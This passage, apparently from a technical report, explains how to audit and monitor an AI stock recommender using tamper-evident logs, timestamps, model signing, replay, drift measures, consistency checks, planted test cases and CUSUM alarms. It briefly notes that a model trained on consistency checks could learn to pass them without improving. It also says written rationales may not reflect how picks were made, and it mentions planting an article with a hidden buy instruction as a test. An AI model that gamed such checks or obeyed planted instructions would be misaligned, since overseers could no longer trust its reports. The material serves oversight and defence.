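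The auditor also wants to know that the firm has only added records since her last visit. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how a log can prove this. In its example of a log with seven entries, proving that the first four are unchanged takes one hash, because those four form a complete block of the tree, while proving it for the first three takes four hashes. An auditor who kept January's root can therefore check in December that all of January's records are still there, without reading any of them.

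### Proof of time

If the firm emails its root to an auditor, the auditor can vouch for the date it arrived, but others have to trust her. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, tried to reduce the need for this trust. They first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of each document, but this approach exposes the document to the service and fails if the copy is lost.

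In the improved version, the client sends only a hash. The service adds the date and time and returns both with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The service never receives the document and does not need to store anything.

The timestamping service could still sign a false date as a favour, so Haber and Stornetta link the certificates by having each one contain information from those before it. To back-date a stock list to last March, the service would have to insert the list's hash into certificates that strangers have held since March. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of false certificates long enough to exhaust whoever is checking. In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Mike Just demonstrated a collusion attack on this scheme and warned that secure components do not guarantee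 a secure protocol.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects a random group of users, who all sign and date it. If one user in ten is dishonest and a timestamp needs 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes to find one that selects only accomplices.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document may be much older. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) pointed out that to show it is no older than some moment, the document has to include something nobody could have predicted before then. Record 427 includes a headline from 18:42 on 30 September. If the firm stamps the record before the market opens at 9:30 the next morning, an outsider can date it to a window of less than 15 hours.

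The firm needs only one stamp a month, for the root that covers all ten new records. But it may have to renew old stamps, because the service takes six years to judge and the hash function could be broken in that time. Haber and Stornetta warn that such a break would make every earlier stamp doubtful. Their remedy is to stamp the old certificates with a newer method before the break happens.

### Public logs

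Laurie and colleagues specify Certificate Transparency, a system that uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of website certificates. Browsers rely on these certificates to confirm who owns a website, so a wrongly issued one could let an impostor pose as a bank. Issuers record certificates in the logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. The logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate. Version 2.0 of the protocol is experimental. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

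It could therefore log stock recommendations too, and this would help keep the record complete. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log every certificate. A subscriber's app could likewise ignore any stock list without proof that it is in the log.

A dishonest firm might keep two logs, one for subscribers and one for the auditor, each internally consistent. The specification has no defence against this, so Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the log's operator is dishonest. They require everyone who receives a root to pass it to auditors immediately, so that the auditors can compare the roots that different people received. The recommender's firm could also print its 64-character root in a newspaper once a month.

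### Committing to a pick before the outcome

The firm sells its picks, so it won't want to publish them on the morning they come out. It can publish a commitment instead:

1. On the first trading day, the firm adds a long random number to its list, hashes the two together and publishes the hash.
2. It sends the list to subscribers and keeps the random number secret.
3. Twelve months later, it publishes the list and the random number.
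4. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

Without the random number, outsiders could find the picks by guessing. If the firm commits to each pick separately and the exchange lists 5,000 companies, a laptop can hash all 5,000 names in a fraction of a second and look for a match. Committing to the whole list at once may not help much. There are about 36 billion ways to choose ten stocks from the 56 in Wang's tests, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 36 seconds. A 256-bit random number makes guessing infeasible. Each record needs its own random number, because a Merkle proof for one record reveals the hash of its neighbour.

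A commitment can be genuine and still mislead. In an old swindle, a man writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a stock will beat the index over the next month and the other half that it won't. Each month after that, he does the same with only the people who got the correct prediction. After ten months, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. None of her letters is forged or back-dated, and she has good reason to be impressed, because ten guesses in a row would all be right by luck only once in 1,024 tries.

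The swindler could do the same with commitments. He would publish 1,024 hashes, one for each possible sequence of ten predictions. Later he would reveal only the sequence that came true, which would have a matching hash and a real timestamp.

The remedy is to count every commitment. Exactly half of the swindler's 2,046 predictions were right. In a fair log, each commitment has a number and a fixed date for being revealed, and any that stay secret count as wrong. Suppose 66 of the recommender's 120 picks in one year are right. If the firm could leave 20 of the wrong ones unrevealed, its reported success rate would rise from 55% to 66%.

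Even this rule fails if a firm runs several logs under different names and advertises the best one. As with backtests, outsiders don't know how many attempts there were. Cryptography cannot reveal who owns a log, so a regulator or an exchange would have to tie each one to a legal identity.

### Signed models

The record for each pick contains a hash of the model, but an outsider also needs to know who published it. In model signing, the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and digitally signs the list, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Anyone who downloads the model can then check the files against the list and verify who signed it.

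The main specification is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in June 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chip maker has signed all its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, has also integrated it. In May 2026 the latest release of the signing software was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers classed as alpha, an early stage of development.

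A thief with a stolen signing key could publish models in the firm's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends certificates that are tied to the identity of a developer or program and last only long enough to sign one model. Each signature also goes into a public log, so a rogue insider cannot release a model in the firm's name without leaving a trace.

A signature on a file shows who published it, but not whether that file produced today's list. In a 2026 proposal to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif claims that no system in commercial use signs each output and ties it to a model version and its training data. The proposal describes a chain of signatures that would do this, but it is one person's draft, not a standard. Even a signed output would only be the firm's own statement about what it ran.

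### Replaying a recommendation

An auditor can test an audit record by loading the recorded model, giving it the recorded inputs and comparing its output with the recorded one. With most conventional programs, a different result would mean that something in the record is wrong, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has tampered with the model or the record.

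Part of this variation is deliberate, because the program usually chooses each token at random from the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove that part, because the program then always takes the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

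The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which they add numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied words is chosen, or which of two nearly tied stocks is tenth on a list. An auditor whose replay produced a different tenth stock could not tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference.

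Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts this slowdown at about 61.5%, and at about 34% for a later version by the makers of SGLang, a popular program for running models.

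The slowdown is larger in some settings. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and proposes checking and redoing only the answers that need it. *CoRun* (2026) found that one type of calculation can run up to 36 times slower, and avoids this by controlling how the server schedules requests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), though this is the company's own assessment.

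These modes do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in SGLang and in vLLM, another popular program. With a Llama model, most setups gave identical results throughout. With a Gemma model, every setup failed some comparisons in all four kinds of test, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons between processing a prompt whole and processing it in pieces. The tests compared the model's raw scores for each possible next token, so many of the differences may not have changed the output text.

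Qin and colleagues wrote a program and mathematically proved that it is repeatable, given some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but runs more slowly than the standard modes. The proof holds only for a fixed setup, not across types of hardware, compiler versions or number formats. A firm that wants to replay a list six years later may therefore have to keep an old graphics card working.

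The stock recommender can avoid most of these drawbacks. It makes one list a month, so even doubling the computing time would hardly matter. It can also run the job alone on its own machine, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces the same results. Neither option is available if another company hosts the model.

### Checking a model that someone else runs

A provider can save money by secretly replacing the advertised model with a smaller one. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to check for this that adds no work for the provider. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker can replay a sample of answers and distinguish small rounding differences from a change of model. If 1% of answers came from a smaller model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

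But the checker needs the model's weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed commercial models never have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of defences, found only one check of this kind that a customer can run alone. This check compares a set of the service's answers with answers from the reference model, and with ten samples per prompt it detected various distortions with a median power of 77.4%. Customers of a closed model can compare new answers only with old ones. The recommender's firm could still send the same test prompts every month and learn that its host had changed something, though not what.

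Providers that cooperate can supply stronger evidence by attaching fingerprints of the model's internal values, which a checker with the weights can compare. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that an existing method of this kind, TOPLOC, detected 82.6% of changes in tests, while the paper's own method detected 96%. Specialised chips can also certify which program they ran, but users then have to trust the chip maker.

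A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust by showing that a particular committed model produced an output, without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but that creating one is slow. One system, zkLLM, takes almost 15 minutes to create a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token.

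If that rate held for longer texts, proving a stock list based on 100,000 tokens of news and accounts would take about 11 hours. That is too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for advice with a one-year horizon. The larger obstacles are that leading commercial models are much bigger and that these proofs usually cover a simplified copy of the model that uses less precise numbers. Song tries to prove what actually ran by checking random parts of the calculation, but under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

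| Method | What the checker needs | Reported cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Weights, full record and the same setup | About 34% to 62% more time in early versions | Identical output, bit for bit |
| Replay with a shared seed (*DiFR*) | Weights, inputs and seed | None for the provider | Statistical |
| Fingerprints of internal values (TOPLOC) | Weights, inputs and the provider's cooperation | 0.14 seconds after each answer | Statistical: 82.6% of changes detected |
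| Comparison of answers | Reference model, or old answers from the same service | Ten samples per prompt | Statistical: median power of 77.4% |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | The proof and the published commitment | Almost 15 minutes per 2,048 tokens | Cryptographic |

Proofs can take less computation if their guarantees are weaker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove it. The faster method relies on an assumption about how far apart the internal values of different models are, as well as on cryptography.

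### What a sound log leaves open

A log preserves inputs whether or not they are true. If a price feed drops a digit, record 427 will contain the wrong price, with a valid hash and timestamp. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and Song's proofs do not cover whether information from outside tools is true. The firm can reduce the risk by storing files signed by the data supplier and comparing two suppliers' prices before the model runs.

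The written rationale is another weak point. A language model may write that it chose Aldmoor Instruments because of rising profits, but this explanation may have little to do with how it made the pick. The trading agents in *Profit Mirage* mostly kept their predictions when their inputs changed, so explanations that cited those inputs would often have been wrong. With a replayable record, an auditor can test the explanation by changing the profit figure and running the model again. If the stock stays on the list, rising profits were probably not decisive.

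Someone also has to review the log, as Two Sigma's unreviewed tickets showed. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows which entries nobody will audit. Auditors should therefore choose entries unpredictably, and a program can check every entry as it arrives and raise an alarm.

Full records can conflict with privacy. The recommender sends everyone the same list, but a service that gives personal advice would have to record each client's age, savings and debts. The firm can keep these details outside the shared log and log only a hash of them combined with a random number. If it later deletes the details and the random number, the remaining hash in practice reveals nothing about the client. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a firm delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it removed no others. But once a client's details are deleted, nobody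 can reconstruct the advice based on them, so the firm has to decide how long to keep them, within its legal duties.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because the provider needs to publish only hashes of its prompts and weights. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can inspect the originals. But subscribers must then rely on the auditor's word for everything except when each version was recorded and whether it has changed.

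### Who should hold the keys and copies

Anyone with the firm's signing key can produce records that look genuine, so the people who build or change the models should not hold it. A separate team can keep it in a device that signs files without releasing the key. Timestamps should come from a service the firm doesn't control.

As many parties as possible should keep copies of the roots. Subscribers, the auditor and the public can all do this easily, and the firm would then have to deceive all of them to rewrite its history.

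The firm needs to keep the full records in at least two places, because a hash can show that a record has changed but cannot restore the original. An outside custodian, such as the auditor, should hold a second copy that the firm's staff cannot edit or delete. This copy should include the random numbers for unrevealed commitments, because the firm could otherwise claim to have lost them when the picks did badly. The custodian should also keep every approved version of the parameters, in case someone has to calculate the losses from an unauthorised change.

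## Monitoring before outcomes are known

An audit trail helps people reconstruct a failure once somebody has noticed it. Judging the stock recommender by its outcomes takes years, but other signals are available sooner, some the same morning. Most of these are proxies, which the firm can measure now and use in place of later outcomes.

| When it arrives | Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
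|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Live code, parameters and data compared with approved versions | Unauthorised changes, a missed server | Mistakes in the approved version |
| At once | Consistency checks and planted cases | Contradictory answers, known errors | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Within days | Changes in the inputs, unusual picks, departure from the strategy | A broken price feed, a copied model | A market that has stopped rewarding the strategy |
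| Within weeks | Challenger models, partial outcomes | A sudden change in the picks, very large errors | Errors that all the models share |
| Within years | Full outcomes | A lower success rate | Little, but the news comes late |

### At once: the approved version

Before each list goes out, a program can hash the live files on every server and compare the hashes with the approved ones. This check would have caught the missed server at Knight Capital and the altered parameters at Two Sigma. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such controls. One system it describes applies the idea of a Merkle tree to a model's data, preparation scripts, settings and weights.

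A firm can check old data, but not new data, against an approved version. If last March's prices differ from the copy the firm stored in March, either the supplier has corrected them or somebody has changed them, and the firm should find out which. Ordinary computer monitoring doesn't help much here because, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model can get worse while processor load and memory use look normal.

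### Within days: drift and unusual picks

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. The first kind is input drift and the second is concept drift. Input drift is easy to measure because it doesn't depend on outcomes. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the data into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in an earlier period:

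index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If chip makers made up 10% of the recommender's picks last year and make up 40% this year, the population stability index, which measures how much a distribution has changed, is 0.54. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as drift, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). The recommender makes only ten picks a month, too few for a reliable monthly comparison, but if it scores all 5,000 listed companies to choose them, the firm can compare those scores with the previous month's.

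Solozobov tested four such measures on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and used it to score each later year's borrowers. To simulate concept drift, Solozobov then switched up to a quarter of the outcomes between "repaid" and "defaulted" without changing the applications, and none of the four measures changed.

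This had to happen, because the measures use only the applications and the model's scores. The same would happen with any monitor that doesn't use outcomes. Suppose companies with rising profits tend to beat the index until investors notice the pattern and bid up those companies' shares in advance. The profit figures and the recommender's confidence look the same as before, but its picks no longer beat the index.

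The measures also raised alarms when nobody had tampered with the data. The index for the applications exceeded 0.5 in every year after 2008, and the combined alert was "critical" every year from 2011. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But people can't use a constant alarm to decide when to act. Comparing each year with the previous one would trigger fewer alarms but could miss a slow change. Solozobov also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice.

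When a system's inputs drift, the cause matters more than the size of the change. A price feed that drops a digit and a stock-market crash can both shift the inputs sharply, but only the faulty feed needs repair. Nirujan and colleagues describe a method that maps how parts of a system affect one another and traces a shift back to its likely source.

Some warning signs are specific to investing. The firm can check whether the list exceeds its limit of three picks per industry, or whether a strategy sold as buying cheap companies has started to buy expensive ones. It can also measure how closely its models' scores agree. At Two Sigma, the altered models had allegedly become near-copies of others, which should have raised the correlation between their scores. If two models' scores for 5,000 companies normally have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.013. The true uncertainty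 is larger because some companies are related, but a jump to 0.9 would be obvious on the first day.

### Within weeks: challengers and partial outcomes

A challenger is a second model that receives the same inputs as the live one, often without anyone acting on its answers. Solozobov reports that the payments company Adyen runs "ghost" models this way to see when they diverge from the live model. For the recommender, a frozen copy of last year's version would be an easy challenger to set up. If the two lists usually share six stocks but share only one this month, someone should find out why, though the disagreement doesn't show which list is better.

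Partial outcomes are early results that give some indication of the final one. A lender can see missed payments long before a loan is due, and a card company gets some early signs of fraud before customers' disputes are settled. A stock pick's return after one month is also a partial outcome, but it contains very little information. If a pick has a 55% chance of beating the index over a year and its advantage builds up evenly, its chance of being ahead after one month is only about 51.4%. Telling that from a coin toss with the usual error rates takes roughly 7,400 picks, or more than 60 years of lists, compared with 617 picks using one-year returns.

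One-month returns can still reveal a very bad list, such as one on which three companies go bankrupt. The firm could also ask the model for predictions that can be checked within about three months, such as whether each company's next quarterly profit will rise. These would test part of the model's reasoning. But a model that forecasts profits well can still pick stocks badly, because prices may already reflect those profits.

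### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models output a probability that each answer is correct, and researchers have tried to use these probabilities to estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. The simplest method is to average them. If the average probability across the recommender's 120 picks is 57%, the estimated accuracy is 57%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that picks given a 57% probability succeed about 57% of the time, and modern neural networks are often overconfident.

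Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs only a set of older cases with known outcomes:

1. Take 1,000 old picks, of which 550 were right.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 550 of them exceed, say 56%.
3. Count how many of the new picks exceed 56%. If 48% of them do, the estimated accuracy is 48%.

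The method assumes that if the share of picks above the threshold matched the success rate on old data, it will also match on new data. The picks above the threshold need not be the right ones.

In tests on images and text, the method's estimates were usually much closer to the truth than those of earlier methods. When one model moved from a standard set of photographs to newly collected or differently styled ones, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. The method did much worse when the new images showed varieties the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar breeds of a known kind of animal. Its average errors on four such data sets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

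Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change. Suppose half of the recommender's picks used to be companies with rising profits, and it was right on 60% of those and 50% of the others, or 55% overall. Now 80% of its picks have rising profits. If each group succeeds as often as before, its accuracy is now 58%. If rising profits have become so common that they no longer help predict which picks will succeed, its accuracy may be 50%. The inputs and confidence levels could be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which accuracy is correct.

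The 58% comes from another standard method, reweighting old results to match the new mix of cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that only the inputs have changed, not their relation to outcomes. A financial firm can rarely be sure that this assumption holds.

Recent work has reduced the errors but still relies on the assumption. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues gave each type of answer its own threshold. Across 197 shifts in three image-classification tasks, this cut the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 points to 3.5. When the new data contained only the two rarest types of image, even the improved methods were off by an average of 21.7 points.

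*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own outputs are a poor guide when the data change, because the change amplifies the model's biases. Its method combines those outputs with the outputs of an outside model trained on much broader data. This could help with photographs, but the outside model's training data doesn't include next year's returns either. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, track gradual changes, estimate how uncertain the result is, and ask people to label a few cases when the uncertainty grows too large. A hospital can pay a doctor to look at 50 more scans, but nobody can label a stock pick until its outcome is known.

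Even an estimation error of 3.5 points would be too large for the recommender, because its entire advantage over a coin toss is 5 points. If it lost all its skill, an error that size could hide most of the drop. The method is more useful for systems whose accuracy can fall by 20 or 30 points.

### Labels from another source

Sometimes another record contains nearly the right answer. Hospitals use AI tools to flag urgent scans, and a radiologist later writes a report on each scan anyway. Nirujan and colleagues describe how Coombs and colleagues use these reports in Assess-AI, a monitoring registry run by the American College of Radiology. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each de-identified report. The registry uses this diagnosis as a surrogate label, a stand-in for the ground truth, and compares it with the AI tool's answer. Hospital staff examine the cases where the two disagree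 and send back what they find.

According to ACR's *Assess-AI*, the registry also tracks the scanning equipment, protocols and software versions, and compares each hospital with similar ones. This can help a hospital tell a fault in its own scanner from a weakness in the AI tool.

Surrogate labels contain errors of their own. To check a triage tool, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language-model agents to search reports on 29,766 head scans for bleeding in the skull. The best result was an AUC of 0.78. AUC measures how well a system ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

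Errors in the labels can hide part of a decline in a tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool and the labels each give the right yes-or-no answer on 90% of scans, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of scans. If the tool's accuracy falls five points to 85%, agreement falls only four points, to 78%. If the tool and the labels tend to fail on the same difficult scans, the decline may be even harder to see.

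Stock picks have no good equivalent of a radiologist's report. A radiologist reports on bleeding that is already there, while a stock analyst who rates one of the recommender's picks is making another forecast. If the analyst agrees with the recommender, that may only show that both relied on the same news.

### Checks that need no right answer

When software testers don't know the correct output, they can change a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) traces this method, called metamorphic testing, to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. For example, if a company replaces each share with two shares at half the price, its business hasn't changed, so the trading recommender's advice shouldn't change either.

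Metamorphic tests are one kind of consistency check. The table gives some others for the recommender, with answers that would fail.

| Check | What must hold | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A different company name doesn't change the advice | "Buy" under the real name, "avoid" under an invented one |
| Negation | The chances of beating and not beating the index sum to one | 57% and 53% |
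| Consequence | Beating the index by 10 points is no more likely than beating it at all | 60% and 57% |
| Condition | Chance of a rate cut × chance of beating the index if there is a cut = chance of both | 40%, 70% and 35% (should be 28%) |
| Adding up | Predicted returns relative to the index, weighted by company size, average zero across the index | Every stock in the index beats it |

Renaming the company is the least strict of these tests, since a famous brand may be worth something that the accounts don't show. But if the advice changes whenever the model is given the real name, the model may be relying on the company's reputation or on remembered prices. The model may still recognize a large company under a new name.

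Consistency checks are quick and cheap enough that the firm can run hundreds before it sends out each list of recommendations. If two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied consistency checks to tasks where people can't judge the answers well. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse as well as better over time, although records can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The researchers could find these inconsistencies without knowing the best chess move or the right bail decision.

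### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The firm mainly wants to know whether a more consistent forecaster is also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with language models that estimated the chances of future events. They compared different kinds of contradiction by the profit a trader could make from each without risk.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, and trades at those prices. A trader could sell it both bets for $1.10 in total and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. In the researchers' version, the forecaster's prices move as the trader bets, which reduces the guaranteed profit. For the negation check, with a as the forecast for the event and b as the forecast for its negation, the profit is:

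profit = −2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite give a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, which was the limit for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they give a profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much. The gap matters more near certainty because the difference between a 1% chance and an 11% chance is more significant than the difference between 50% and 60%.

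The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They built related questions for ten kinds of check and tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. They excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

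The table shows the correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score. A high positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Condition check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

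The condition check did well on both sets, perhaps because passing it requires a coherent picture of how events depend on one another. The negation check, which is the easiest to explain, was useless on the news questions. The combined score was only slightly better than a test of general knowledge, so the correlation is probably due in part to stronger models doing better at everything. Strong models could still be inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

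These results compare different forecasters, but the recommender's firm needs to notice when a single system gets worse. The experiment doesn't show that a model becomes less consistent as its accuracy falls, and concept drift could ruin the picks without making any of them contradictory. A sudden rise in contradictions is a good reason to investigate, but their absence is only weak evidence that the success rate has held up.

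### Planted cases

The firm can also mix in cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the scans they see. For the recommender, the firm could invent companies that should not reach the list, such as one whose debts far exceed its assets, one whose accounts don't add up, or one whose price is missing a digit. It could also add an article with a hidden instruction to buy one of these stocks.

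A few planted cases are enough to reveal a serious fault. If an update makes the recommender accept one in five companies that it should reject, 14 planted cases have about a 96% chance of exposing the fault. The firm must make the invented companies look real, keep them out of the training data so that the model can't learn to recognise them, and keep them off the list subscribers receive.

Planted cases can test whether the recommender still avoids known mistakes, but not whether it still picks stocks that beat the index, because nobody can construct a realistic company that is certain to do so. Past cases with known returns don't solve this problem, because a language model may have been trained on those returns.

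The firm can test its monitors in the same way. Nirujan and colleagues describe a tool called Augur that adds artificial drift to data before a system goes live, to find out which measures change when performance falls. The firm could change a parameter in a test copy of the recommender and see who notices and how quickly.

### Within years: a running sum

When outcomes finally arrive, the firm can use them as they come instead of waiting for a fixed sample of 617. A CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", is a running score that rises with bad results and falls with good ones. To detect a fall from 55% to 50%, it works like this:

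1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.105 for each wrong pick.
3. Subtract 0.095 for each right pick, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 3.

Each number is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the result if the success rate has fallen to 50%, divided by its probability if the rate is still 55%. This gives ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.105 for a wrong pick and ln(0.50/0.55) = −0.095 for a right one. The sum tends to drift down at 55% and up at 50%, in both cases by only about 0.005 per pick. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, years of good results do not delay a later alarm.

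If the sum is at zero when the success rate falls, the alarm comes after an average of about 425 outcomes, or about 42 months at ten outcomes a month. Outcomes from the first affected list arrive only after 12 months, so the total delay is about four and a half years. If the rate stays at 55%, a false alarm occurs on average once every 3,600 outcomes, or 30 years. A common approximation that treats the sum as moving smoothly gives roughly 400 outcomes before a true alarm and 3,200 before a false one, because it ignores the size of the steps.

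A lower threshold makes the alarm faster but less reliable. At a threshold of 2, the alarm takes about 240 outcomes, or three years including the wait, and false alarms come about every eight years. Larger falls are easier to detect. At a threshold of 3, a fall to 40% would trigger the alarm after about 115 outcomes, in just under two years.

These figures assume that the picks are independent. If picks within each list had a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, false alarms would be roughly three times as frequent. The chart also relies on the 55% rate, which the firm never knows exactly. If the true rate was 52% all along, the sum will eventually reach 3 even though the rate never declined.

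The firm can run the same kind of chart on signals that arrive sooner, such as failed consistency checks. If the share of failed checks rises from 10% to 20%, a chart designed for that change would raise the alarm after fewer than 100 checks, which the firm could run in a morning. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, American Express, 2025) applies related methods from industrial quality control to models whose outcomes arrive late. It reports better detection than earlier methods for the same computing effort, though the evidence is from simulations.

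### How proxies mislead

Consistency checks rule out some wrong answers, but many wrong answers are consistent with each other. For example, a recommender that gives every stock a 50% chance of beating the index passes the renaming and negation checks, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between stocks.

Comparing several models may not help, because they may all be wrong in the same way. Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains two models on the same data and uses their disagreement rate as an estimate of their error rate. On Amazon product reviews, the estimate was off by an average of 17.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for thresholded confidence. Shared mistakes would cause this kind of error, because models that make the same mistake don't disagree. Even trading models from different companies may share mistakes, because they learn from much the same news.

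A proxy also becomes less informative once people optimize for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

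Thresholded confidence is even easier to defeat. If the threshold is 56% and a retrained recommender gives every pick a 60% chance, the estimated accuracy is 100%. This can happen unintentionally, because a developer who keeps whichever version has the highest estimated accuracy will tend to end up with an overconfident one. So the people who build the model should not see the planted cases or choose the checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random, or having an adversary generate ones the model is likely to fail.

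### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm is useless if nobody reads it, as happened with the emails at Knight. Nirujan and colleagues report that teams that receive many alerts without clear meaning come to ignore them or switch the monitoring off. Responsibility is often unclear as well, because the data, the model and the software that runs it may belong to different teams. Each alarm therefore needs a named person and a prearranged action. Solozobov suggests a series of responses, from more manual review and more cautious rules to a committee review or a return to an earlier version. For the recommender, the firm could divide the work like this:

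| Alarm | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A live file doesn't match the approved version | A program, then the manager on duty | The list, automatically |
| A price feed looks wrong | The data team, the same day | Picks that depend on the feed |
| Too many failed consistency checks, or any failed planted case | A reviewer outside the modelling team | The list, until she finds the cause or restores an earlier version |
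| The challenger's list is very different | The same reviewer | Only the disputed picks, while she examines them |
| The running sum reaches 3 | A committee that can retire the model | New lists from this version, and advertising based on its record |

The right response depends on the cause. If somebody has changed a parameter, restoring the approved version brings back the recommender's advantage. Restoring it won't help if the market has changed. Withholding the list would then save subscribers their fees and trading costs, but it wouldn't restore the lost gains. This is another reason to compare the files every day, because the firm can then already rule out an unauthorised change to them when the running sum raises an alarm.

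The person who stops the list also needs protection from pressure to restart it. Most alarms will be false, and each cancelled list costs subscribers some expected gain and embarrasses the firm. The modeller whose work is under suspicion should not be able to lift the stop, and whoever lifts it should record the reason in the audit trail.

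## Human review when the reviewer cannot tell the right answer

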